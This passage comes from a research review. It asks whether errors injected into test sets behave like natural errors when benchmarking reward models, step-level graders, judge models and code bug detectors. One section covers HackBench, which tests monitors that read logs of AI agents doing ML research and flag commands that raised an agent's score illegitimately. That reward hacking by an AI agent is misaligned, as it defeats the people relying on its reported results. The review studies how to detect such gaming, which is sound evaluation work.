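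Later work on learners' English has paid more attention to the proportions of different errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) bases the relative frequencies of its injected errors on collections of real learner writing. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compares error types in generated and authentic essays using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The mix of types was broadly similar, but the generated essays had fewer errors per 100 words. Tests of reward models probably have the same mismatch, because an edited answer usually has one error while a failed attempt may have several. Each additional error gives the reward model another chance to detect that the answer is wrong.

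### When natural errors are too rare

Sometimes there are hardly any natural errors to compare with the injected ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench to test models that monitor AI agents doing machine-learning research. The monitor reads a record of an agent's work and must identify any commands that raised the agent's score illegitimately. Natural cases were rare and covered only a few types, so the researchers added 128 injected cases to 41 natural ones.

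Each monitor's published score is an average over all 169 cases, so it doesn't show whether monitors do better on the injected ones. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, has an average F-measure of 64.9 out of 100. Injected cases make up 76% of the test, so that average is consistent with anything from 85.7 on injected cases and zero on natural ones to 53.6 on injected cases and 100 on natural ones. If, more plausibly, Claude scored 20 points higher on injected cases than on natural ones, its score on natural cases would be about 50, or 15 points below the published figure. Four other monitors score between 50.9 and 53.0, close enough that the natural cases alone could change their order. The cases are public, so anyone who can identify the natural ones could calculate separate scores.

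There is some reason to expect a gap between injected errors and the errors models make. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that detectors of malicious add-ons for AI agents tended to have lower and more variable scores on add-ons collected in the wild than on artificial ones.

The natural cases in HackBench may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the monitors. The researchers used it to search for candidates, which people then checked, so the test excludes any cases it missed. Writing the injected cases does not seem to have helped GLM-5.2 much, since it had the lowest score of the eight monitors, at 32.3.

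*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) handled a similar shortage differently, using injected violations to develop its detectors but leaving them out of the final evaluation. This keeps injected cases from distorting the score, but it leaves only 41 test cases, so a pass-or-fail score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. A benchmark builder can use both kinds of cases by publishing separate scores for natural and injected ones.

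### A procedure for checking a benchmark

Test builders should start with a random sample of real failures from the language model whose answers the reward model will score, on the kind of prompts the language model will get in use. The sample should be random because the failures that raters happen to notice leave out the ones that are hardest to spot. In a random sample of 100 failures, a type that makes up 3% of all failures has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A type that makes up 1% has the same chance in a sample of about 300.

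Researchers also have to check that the failures are real. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Language models wrote most of the faulty code, and automatic simulation had flagged it as wrong. In six of 120 cases, the code was equivalent to the correct version and failed only because of a quirk of the simulation. Those six cases accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers appeared to miss.

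The same people should then sort both the natural and the injected errors by type, using one list and without knowing which errors are which. This avoids the doubt about the 2018 grammar comparison. The list needs an "other" category, since the share of natural errors placed there estimates how much the benchmark lacks. An answer may contain several errors, so it helps to classify each answer by its first wrong step, where Wu and colleagues cut their solutions, and to record the number of errors separately.

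The builder can then compare the shares of each error type to see whether reweighting is enough or some types need new pairs. But small samples exaggerate the total variation distance. Two random samples of 100 errors each, drawn from the same mixture of five equally common types, will be about 0.11 apart on average, so only a distance well above that is evidence of a real mismatch.

Matching types can still hide differences in wording or style. To find them, the builder can run the test that OpenAI's discriminators did not cover: train a classifier to tell injected wrong answers from natural wrong answers to the same problems, and try it on answers it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each kind, the best possible classifier is right with probability

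½ (1 + TV),

where TV is now the distance between the two sets of whole answers, not just their types. A classifier that is right 80% of the time therefore shows a distance of at least 0.6. One that stays at 50% shows only that it found no difference, and a stronger one might.

The builder of a test set shouldn't keep adjusting the injected errors until one particular classifier fails to detect them. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of artificial company records and a detector that looks for signs of artificial data. The detector flagged 55.2% of the records at first and none after five rounds of revision, but its reports had guided those revisions. The zero shows that the records no longer carry the signs this detector looks for, and a new detector would better test whether they look real.

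Wu and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether injected and natural errors occur at equally difficult steps. The builder can cut each wrong answer off just before the error, have the language model continue it several times, and count how often the next step is correct. If the model usually gets the step right where the builder injected an error but wrong where a natural error occurred, the injected errors are probably too easy to catch, however realistic they look.

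Finally, the builder should compare reward models' accuracy on natural and injected errors of the same type. Mahmud's study shows how to set up a fair comparison, though it combines all error types. For each of 42 chip designs, he had the correct code, a version with a real bug made by a language model, and a version in which a program had altered one operator. The 12 reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgements (5.6%) and the injected bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%), and ten of the 12 missed more real bugs than injected ones. They wrongly rejected the correct code at similar rates in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, since the code was the same. Each set of 504 judgements covers only 42 designs, so a few real bugs that fooled several reviewers could account for much of the gap.

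This last comparison needs the most data. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy takes roughly 290 natural and 290 injected pairs of each error type, if the results are independent and the builder wants an 80% chance of finding the difference. Five types would need about 1,450 natural errors. A builder with fewer natural errors can pool the types and look only for large gaps. It helps to include several reward models, because switching from injected to real faults in DataTrace raised one model's score and lowered another's.

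## Injected and natural errors in tests of step-by-step grading

Labelling more than a thousand natural errors is a lot of work, but people have already done it in mathematics to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Such tests need labels that show which step is wrong. Two widely used ones are ProcessBench (2025), which uses mistakes that language models made while trying to solve problems, and PRMBench (2025), which uses errors that a language model edited into correct solutions.

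### Construction and scoring

ProcessBench consists of about 3,400 solutions by various language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed from easiest to hardest. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that it had none.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. A process reward model succeeds on a flawed solution only if it identifies the marked step as the first error, and on a correct solution only if it finds no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed solutions (a) and correct ones (b), 2ab / (a + b), which is near zero if either accuracy is. For example, Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained a model that passed 96.7% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed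 ones, so it scored 7.6 on that collection. The overall score is usually the average over the four collections.

PRMBench has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its builders started from PRM800K, which also supplied RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and had a language model alter correct solutions according to a list of nine error types. Some types make the reasoning unsound, such as steps that contradict each other. Others, such as a redundant step, needn't involve any false statement. A process reward model judges every step, and its PRMScore is

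½ F_err + ½ F_cor,

where F_err is its F-measure for finding wrong steps and F_cor its F-measure for recognising correct ones.

Most steps are correct, so a high F_cor is easy to get. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a medical test that uses the same formula. They trained one model only on correct reasoning, and it labeled every step correct but still got a PRMScore of 38.5. The ProcessBench formula would have given it zero.

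### Models scored on both tests

Zheng and colleagues list scores on both tests for nine process reward models trained on mathematics. They obtained four of the eighteen scores from their own runs.

| Process reward model | ProcessBench | Rank | PRMBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.1 | 1 | 65.5 | 1 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 56.7 | 2 | 65.3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 3 | 58.3 | 6 |
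| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 4 | 65.1 | 3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 5 | 61.1 | 4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 35.3 | 6 | 60.1 | 5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 7 | 47.0 | 9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 8 | 54.4 | 7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 9 | 54.2 | 8 |

The rankings agree fairly well. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With Σd² = 18 and n = 9, the correlation is 0.85. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, 31 are in the same order on both tests. The estimate is imprecise because there are only nine models, and its approximate 95% interval is 0.4 to 0.97.

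Pisano and Navigli report ProcessBench and PRMBench scores for five models, two from the table and three of their own. Nine of the ten pairs of models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. In the other pair, Skywork-PRM-7B trails one of their models by 2 points on ProcessBench but leads it by 4 on PRMBench.

The gaps between models agree much less well across the two benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B are 31 points apart on ProcessBench but only 0.4 points apart on PRMBench, where they would look equally good. Difficulty explains part of this discrepancy. In Pisano and Navigli's results, the gap is 12 points on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 45 on the Omni-MATH part, which consists of olympiad problems. PRMBench has no such collection because its problems come from PRM800K, which draws on MATH. But the gap is still 24 points on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so difficulty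 can't explain all of the discrepancy.

The PRMScore formula probably explains some of the rest. On PRMBench, both models have an F-measure of around 90 for correct steps and around 40 for wrong ones, and averaging the two scores obscures most of the difference between the models on ProcessBench.

The two benchmarks also differ in their overlap with training data. Because PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, Pisano and Navigli leave every model trained on PRM800K out of that comparison. ProcessBench overlaps less with PRM800K. The two share some MATH test problems, which ProcessBench's builders removed before training on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K falls from third place on ProcessBench to sixth on PRMBench, although one would expect its training data to give it an unusual advantage there. If the overlap did help, something else hurt it more. Without that model, the correlation for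 the other eight is 0.93.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model on medical reasoning with inserted errors, then used the same measure to evaluate it on both mathematics tests without further training. It caught 53.1% of the wrong steps in ProcessBench and 24.7% of those in PRMBench, while accepting 95.4% and 97.8% of the correct steps. For this model, the edited errors were much harder to catch than the natural ones, which matches OpenAI's experience with inserted bugs and contradicts the RewardBench 2 comparison. But the two tests also define errors differently. PRMBench penalizes a model for accepting a step that is true but redundant, which many mathematicians would also accept.

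### How MedPRMBench chooses its errors

MedPRMBench, first released in April 2026, extends PRMBench's nine error types to 14 for medical reasoning, including invented patient details and missed safety checks. It has 6,500 test questions, each with one correct and one altered solution. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians reviewed them.

The mix of types follows an explicit rule. For each question, a language model decides which of the 14 types could sensibly occur. Three types, including false medical facts, count as suitable for every question. The rule then calculates a demand for each suitable type,

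demand = target share − share so far,

and draws one to three types at random, with probabilities proportional to demand. A type that has reached its target keeps a tiny minimum probability.

Suppose false medical facts make up 9% of the errors so far, against a target of 12%, and differential diagnoses (lists of possible conditions) with too few entries also make up 9%, against a target of 10%. The demands are 3 points and 1 point, so if every other suitable type has reached its target, the rule draws a false fact about three times as often as a shortened list. Over thousands of questions, this pushes the mix towards the targets, regardless of which errors models actually make.

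Zheng and colleagues call these shares a design target, though 12% and 10% are the only targets they give when they set out the rule. They mention no survey of actual reasoning errors behind those two figures. They acknowledge that their errors may be distributed differently from natural ones, and they suggest checking this with a set of natural errors annotated by physicians.

The mix of error types in the finished benchmark differs from the two published targets. The published counts add up to 42,773 type labels on 13,370 altered solutions, including those for training. False medical facts make up 19% of the labels, against a target of 12%, and shortened lists of diagnoses make up 9%, against a target of 10%. Solutions average 3.2 types each, although the rule draws at most three, so later stages must have added some. The physicians probably did this, since they could correct the types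 assigned to each step. The final mix therefore reflects both the designers' targets and the way the physicians classified errors. The mix affects a model's score because some types are much harder to detect than others. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained detected 97.5% of altered quantities but 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

The review also found errors that nobody had inserted. Physicians judged the original, supposedly correct reasoning to be wrong in 12.2% of records (17.7% of those written by human experts and 5.3% of those written by a model). Anyone who builds a test by altering reference solutions without such a review would label some natural errors "correct". The errors in model-written reasoning, which by these percentages number several hundred, could also be the beginning of the natural test set that Zheng and colleagues propose. The usable number is smaller, because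 three language models voted on the physicians' corrections and rejected some of them.

Good results on errors made this way may not carry over to other tests. Zheng and colleagues trained three models, one based on Llama 3.1 and two on Qwen3, on MedPRMBench's training questions, whose errors came from the same procedure. The Llama model had the highest PRMScore on MedPRMBench, at 87.2, against 86.6 and 86.4 for the Qwen3 models. On ProcessBench it scored 25.2, while they scored 55.3 and 50.7, and it also came last on PRMBench. Llama may simply be weaker at mathematics, but the model's medical score did not predict the gap.

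### Inserted errors with unedited controls

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, September 2026) is an audit of whether judge models notice bad reasoning. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a judge model also approves its reasoning, or chain of thought. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested unedited controls alongside altered answers, as Venkat and Anjali did with their database queries.

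Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two small Qwen3.5 models for problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered copies of each:

- a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, with the final answer still correct;
- the last quarter of the reasoning deleted, with the correct answer put back at the end;
- a wrong final answer after unchanged reasoning;
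- the same wrong answer substituted wherever the correct value appeared.

Each of three judges rated every version three times. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted at least twice. R1-distill is the small judge originally used for CoT-Pass@k, and the other two are much larger.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
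| Unedited | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| Wrong number midway | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter deleted | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Wrong final answer | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Wrong answer throughout | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

All three judges accepted solutions with a wrong number midway as often as unedited ones. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but they were more lenient when the wrong value also appeared in the reasoning. If they were checking the mathematics, they should have been stricter with that version, since it contains more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mostly check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

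Under the majority rule, the three judges rejected between 2% and 10% of the unedited solutions. A stricter rule accepts a solution only if all three verdicts approve it. Under that rule, R1-distill rejected 57.8% of the solutions with a wrong number midway and 63.6% of the unedited ones. Without the unedited solutions as controls, 57.8% would look like a moderately good detection rate. Many of these rejections aren't real objections, because the strict rule counts a judgement without a usable verdict as a rejection, and 16.5% of R1-distill's judgements in the study ended that way.

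A tester can correct for this. If a judge rejects a share f of unedited solutions and a share r of altered ones, and its mistaken rejections are equally common in both, the share of errors it actually detects is

(r − f) / (1 − f).

For the deleted quarter under the majority rule, this gives 8% for V4-Flash, 6% for Qwen3.6 and 4% for R1-distill.

The size of the error mattered only when the wrong answer ran through the whole solution. In that condition, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the answers within 1% of the correct value and only 26% of those more than double it. The figures were 34% and 9% for V4-Flash, and 69% and 49% for R1-distill. By choosing how large to make the errors, someone building a test could therefore report that Qwen3.6 catches about three quarters of these wrong answers or fewer than a third. Judges accepted at least 86% of the solutions with a wrong number midway, however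 far off the number was, and acceptance of a wrong final answer after unchanged reasoning also varied little with size.

Changing one number midway through a solution also creates an unusual kind of mistake. A model that miscalculates 12 × 15 as 170 will normally use 170 in its next line, but if a program changes 180 to 170 in one place, the next line still uses 180 and the solution continues correctly. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient judge might treat this as a typo. They also didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps.

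Solutions with natural errors can also recover. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that a later step may repair an earlier error, and that PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so the steps after it have no labels. But a model that recovers has to correct its error, for example by redoing the calculation. An edited solution contains no such correction, because the original never went wrong.

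Another of the audit's results suggests that the judges, despite failing on inserted numbers, do respond to other features of a solution. Among ordinary solutions with correct answers, Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of those by recent models but only 61.6% of those by the older Qwen2.5 family. Nobody labelled these solutions, so Qwen3.6 could be rejecting the older models' solutions for real flaws in their reasoning or for an unfamiliar style. If many of the rejected solutions have real flaws, a judge that misses one kind of inserted error still catches some natural ones.

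### Missing steps

The deleted quarter was the only one of the four edits that left something out, and judges barely reacted to it. Park, Deng and colleagues had already found that omissions are hard to notice in written reasoning about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025), they took reasoning without errors and either removed a premise or step, introduced a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error.

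| Version of the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Detected after correcting for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |

The last column applies the formula above to the published percentages. Six models that can read images had the same difficulty, catching 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but has to work out what should have been there to notice an omission.

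How many omissions models catch depends partly on the prompt. With a general prompt, models caught 31% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of the unaltered texts. A prompt that listed the error types raised detection to 79% with the same false alarm rate. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Corrected for false alarms, the detection rates are 14%, 74% and 80%, so the third prompt does little more than make models readier to object. A benchmark that reports only the share of omissions caught would make the third prompt look like a clear improvement.

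Omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify explanations that the same six models wrote for 200 scenarios, and it found omissions in roughly 56 to 68% of them. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of its classifications. The omission rate is still uncertain, because people may disagree about what an explanation of a moral judgement must mention. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. Mathematics has firmer standards for what must be stated, at least for a missing case in a proof.

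The usual edits produce few omissions. Replacing a number, a theorem name or a fact leaves every step in place, and so does adding a redundant step. Some edits remove something, such as the absolute value in *OctoPack*'s first problem. In MedPRMBench, two of the 14 types delete a step, either a prerequisite or a safety check, and they make up 12% of the labels. Three more types rewrite a step and can leave something out by ignoring the patient's circumstances, dismissing alternative answers or shortening the list of diagnoses. Including them raises the share to 29%. Both figures are much lower than Park and colleagues' 56 to 68%, though that range isn't directly comparable because it comes from another subject and counts explanations instead of labels.

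Automatic checks can also remove omissions. To verify that an altered solution contains an error, Zheng and colleagues compare it with the original and label each remaining step as unchanged, replaced or inserted. They discard any solution in which no step was replaced or inserted, which includes any where the editor only deleted a step. The missing prerequisites and safety checks in the benchmark should therefore mostly be cases where the editor also reworded a neighbouring step, which leaves a trace that a plain omission wouldn't. Even so, these were among the hardest error types for the model that Zheng and colleagues trained, which caught 68.8% of the missing safety checks and even fewer of the missing prerequisites. Training on examples with missing safety checks raised detection of that type by about 20 points and slightly increased false alarms on correct solutions.

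## What software research found when injected bugs were replaced by real ones

Software engineers asked whether deliberate errors can stand in for accidental ones long before reward models existed, because they check their tests by breaking programs on purpose. A mutant is a kind of edited error, a copy of a program with one small change that a tool makes by rule, such as replacing + with − or deleting a statement. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the share of mutants it detects is its mutation score. Researchers use this score to compare test suites, assuming that a suite that detects more mutants will also detect more of the faults programmers make by accident.

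### Mutants as stand-ins for real faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared inserted bugs with real ones in Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. The real ones were 38 faults corrected during the program's testing and operation. Across 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each, the average suite detected 75% of the mutants (copies of the program with an inserted bug) and 77% of the real faults.

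They also tested seven much smaller programs in which ten people had inserted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The average test suite's detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for these faults than for mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants resemble real faults and that hand-made faults are unusually hard to detect. Selection partly explains the difficulty, since the original builders had discarded about 38% of the hand-made faults because too many tests detected them, and 18% because they were too hard to detect. OpenAI's contractors applied a similar filter to the bugs they inserted for CriticGPT.

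The close match on Space is limited evidence, because Space was the only program in the study with real faults. Andrews and colleagues also dropped all mutants that no available test detected, assuming that they behaved like the original program. If some of them did contain faults, this removed the faults that were hardest to detect.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) worked on a larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. They called the fault coupled to mutants if adding that test also exposed at least one more mutant, which was true of 73% of the faults.

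Just and colleagues then examined the other 95 faults by hand. Better versions of the usual rules, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, would have produced a coupled mutant for 25 of them. Another 7 needed new rules, such as one that leaves out a call that cleans up text. The researchers could not find a suitable rule for the remaining 63, about 18% of all the faults.

Part of the coupling comes from running more code. The added test detected more mutants 94% of the time when it ran lines that no earlier test had reached, and 59% of the time when it didn't. Even so, a suite's mutation score correlated with its detection of real faults more strongly than the share of code it ran did.

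An injected bug, or mutant, can be useful without resembling a programmer's mistake if the two are coupled, meaning that tests that detect one tend to detect the other. For reward models, the equivalent would be that those that catch more injected errors also catch more natural ones, which is enough to rank them.

Later studies have mostly refined these findings. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), based on almost 15 million mutants, found that mutants were coupled with real high-priority faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Whether mutants can replace real faults can also depend on the use. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization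 on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a comparison of four methods for running the most useful tests first, which concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) examined deep-learning programs, where real faults are scarce and hard to reproduce. It reports that researchers often use mutants there but that nobody had systematically checked how well they represent real faults.

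### One detector on three test sets

Reward models usually only read an answer, so they are closer to machine-learning models that look for bugs by reading code than to test suites, which run the program. Those bug-finding models performed poorly when real bugs replaced injected ones.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, studied variable misuse, in which a programmer uses one variable where another belongs. One real bug they found is in a function that shifts an image by x_px and y_px. The function should check both values against a lower and an upper limit, but the last of its four comparisons uses x_px instead of y_px.

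They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct Python functions and functions with one randomly injected misuse, then tested it on three sets:

- 336 correct functions and 336 functions with injected bugs;
- the same correct functions and 336 functions with real bugs, taken from corrections on GitHub;
- the same real bugs among 61,539 correct functions.

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that point to actual bugs, and recall is the share of bugs that set off an alarm. The detector was nearly perfect on the first set. On the second set, precision fell by 7 points and recall by 56. On the third, precision was 3%.

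The first switch changes the bugs and the second changes how rare they are, so the design separates the two causes. He and colleagues also report that a detector trained only on injected bugs had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.4% on the third set. This means it found 119 of the 336 bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, or 5.4% of them. Adding the 56 points back to 35.4% gives a recall of about 91% on injected bugs. One can use these rates to estimate precision for every combination of bug type and rarity, including one that He and colleagues didn't test.

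| Bugs in the test | Recall | Precision with 336 correct functions | Precision with 61,539 correct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 91% | 94% | 8% |
| Real | 35% | 87% | 3% |

Precision fell almost entirely because bugs were rare, and recall fell entirely because real bugs differ from injected ones. Even if the detector had been as good at finding real bugs as injected ones, about 11 of every 12 alarms on the third set would still have been false.

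This is the base-rate effect. If a share π of functions has a bug, and the detector flags a share R of buggy functions and a share F of correct ones, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The detector's false positive rate, F, is 5.4%. He et al. cite an estimate that correct programs outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to 1. At that ratio, the detector's false alarms would far outnumber the bugs it finds, and its precision would be about 0.3%.

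### What carries over to preference pairs

The fall in recall matters for tests of reward models because the injected and real bugs had the same form, one wrong variable name, so reweighting error types couldn't have corrected the gap. The gap belongs to the within-type term in the earlier arithmetic. Random injection puts the wrong name anywhere, including places where it makes no sense, while programmers presumably make this mistake where the result looks plausible.

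Some of the fall may come from differences between the functions. He and colleagues injected bugs into the 336 correct functions in the test, but the real bugs came from other functions, which may have been harder to judge. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in arithmetic, where injected errors were mostly in steps the model could do.

The base-rate effect can't lower accuracy on preference pairs, because every pair has one wrong answer, however rare wrong answers are in practice. It returns when developers use the reward model to accept or reject single answers, where correct answers may be the rare ones. Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the proofs are correct, 90% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 1 in 100 is correct, about 8% of the accepted proofs are correct. A developer who filters training data this way can't tell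 from pair accuracy which result to expect.

### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

He and colleagues still used injected bugs, but only in the first of two training phases. That phase used 147,409 correct functions and as many altered copies, and was meant to teach the detector what bugs look like in general. The second phase used 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions, and was meant to adapt the detector to real bugs and to how rare they are.

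They used the third test set to compare several kinds of training and see what each phase contributed. The table gives the numbers of bugs found and false alarms, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training | Bugs found, of 336 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 3.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Both kinds mixed in one phase | 81 | about 1,350 | 5.7% |
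| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic rate | 21 | 38 | 35.6% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 46 | 25 | 64.8% |

A detector trained only on real bugs never raised an alarm, because it learned little from 626 examples among so many correct functions. Making injected bugs rare in the second phase of training raised precision tenfold. Using real bugs in that phase instead more than doubled the number of bugs found and cut false alarms by a third. The final detector still misses 86% of the bugs, but its alarms are worth checking.

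The benefit varied with the type of bug. For wrong operators, such as < in place of <=, the two-phase detector found 44% of the bugs with 52% precision. For swapped arguments, real bugs in the second phase raised precision from 44% to 74% but slightly lowered recall.

He and colleagues then ran the final detectors on new repositories and read 100 random warnings for each type. For variable misuse, 60 warnings were correct (50 bugs and 10 code-quality problems), close to the 65% precision on the test set. For swapped arguments, only 20 were bugs or code-quality problems, against 74% on the test set. The 74% came from just 19 alarms, but its Wilson interval, about 51 to 88%, still excludes 20%. Many of the false alarms involved functions specific to one repository that the detector hadn't seen in training. Even with real errors, the test set was not fully realistic, because all its examples,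 including the correct ones, came from repositories with at least one known bug. Bugs were therefore probably more common in it than in the new code.

### Bugs designed to escape a detector

In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead tried to make injected bugs harder to detect. Their tool, BugFarm, finds the statements in a Java method that a detector's underlying model pays least attention to, as measured by attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each token influences the model's representation of the others. It then prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to insert bugs only in those statements, and discards results whose altered statements receive more attention than before.

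The study compared BugFarm with μBERT, which hides part of the code and has a model fill the gap, and LEAM, which learned from real bug fixes how to alter code. A detector built on the code model CodeBERT and trained on LEAM's bugs missed 58.5% of BugFarm's bugs and 41.7% of μBERT's. Detectors trained on μBERT's bugs missed BugFarm's bugs only 1 to 7 percentage points more often than LEAM's. Model-written bugs can therefore be harder to catch than other synthetic bugs, whereas the prompted factual errors in RewardBench 2 were easier to catch than natural ones. BugFarm also chooses where to put each bug and filters the results, so the difficulty of its bugs can't be credited to the language model alone.

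Ibrahimzada and colleagues also trained detectors on real bugs and tested them on synthetic ones. Accuracy was between 49% and 58% for all three tools, where guessing would give 50%. The CodeBERT detector flagged 32% of BugFarm's bugs, but it also flagged 26% of the correct methods, so after correction for false alarms it detected about 8%. For LEAM's bugs, the corrected figure was about 21%. They suggest this is because the real bugs differ in nature from the synthetic ones and came from different projects. This looks like the reverse of the failure that He and colleagues found, but the detectors may have learned little, since the comparison includes no test on real bugs.

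The BugFarm paper doesn't claim that its bugs resemble real ones and treats them as a complement to real bugs, so its test measures ability rather than frequency.

Their labelling also casts doubt on the assumption that an altered program is harmless if it passes all the tests. They collected three human judgements on each of 300 such programs, and in 143 cases the majority called the program a bug. Andrews and colleagues' tests may have been more thorough, but a benchmark builder who relies on tests to label altered programs could mislabel many as correct.

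### Limits of the comparison

The detectors that He and colleagues tested were trained on injected bugs, while most reward models are trained on people's or other models' preferences and encounter injected errors only in the test. A detector may learn to recognize the injector's habits, such as how it chooses variable names, which doesn't help it find real bugs. The 56-point fall in recall may therefore reflect both the loss of this advantage and any extra difficulty of real bugs. Only the extra difficulty would affect a reward model that never trained on injected errors, but both could affect models like those that Zheng and colleagues trained on inserted medical errors.

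Mutation testing avoids most of this problem because developers usually write tests without seeing the mutants, although *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* notes that developers who regularly see mutants write stronger tests in response. But tests execute code, so a mutant that looks correct to a reader may fail them at once.

Mahmud's language-model reviewers of chip designs are more like a reward model, since they read the code without running it. They too missed more real bugs than injected ones, but the gap was about 4 points instead of 56. Language models in 2026 are also far more capable than the 340-million-parameter model behind He and colleagues' detector, so we can't tell from the two gaps how much of the 2022 fall came from training on injected bugs.

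## Filtering, pairing and scoring choices that move accuracy

After collecting wrong answers, natural or injected, test builders must choose which to keep, which correct answer to pair with each, and when to count the reward model as correct. These choices can change the model's accuracy by tens of percentage points while the errors stay the same.

### What filters remove

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) began with 519 chat prompts that call for factual knowledge. GPT-4o answered each prompt and then inserted a factual error into its own answer. Because GPT-4o tends to avoid writing falsehoods, the researchers showed it 23 examples of corrupted sentences, such as one that credits the theory of relativity to Isaac Newton. Annotators kept only the prompts whose original answer was right and whose altered answer contained an error, which left 183 (35%).

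The paper does not break down the failures. Some of the dropped answers presumably contained no error, and removing them makes the labels more reliable. But annotators can only confirm errors they recognise, so the filter probably also removed some obscure or specialised falsehoods, which are also harder for a reward model to detect.

RM-Bench's mathematics and programming pairs contain natural errors, and a different filter shapes them. GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and Liu and colleagues kept the problem only if at least one attempt was right and at least one was wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance of keeping the problem is

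1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 8% for one it solves either 99% or 1% of the time. The filter therefore removes most failures on problems the model almost always or almost never solves. Of the 984 programming prompts, 228 remained.

Malik and colleagues used two models instead of human annotators to check the factuality items in RewardBench 2, and dropped the roughly 30% on which the models disagreed. Filtering by agreement makes a test easier and still lets some wrong labels through. Suppose half of all wrong answers contain an easy error, which each model catches 95% of the time, and half contain a hard one, which each catches 50% of the time. If the models err independently, both catch 90% of the easy errors but only 25% of the hard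 ones, so hard errors fall from half of the wrong answers to 22% of those kept. Both models also miss a quarter of the hard errors, and those answers can enter the test labelled as correct.

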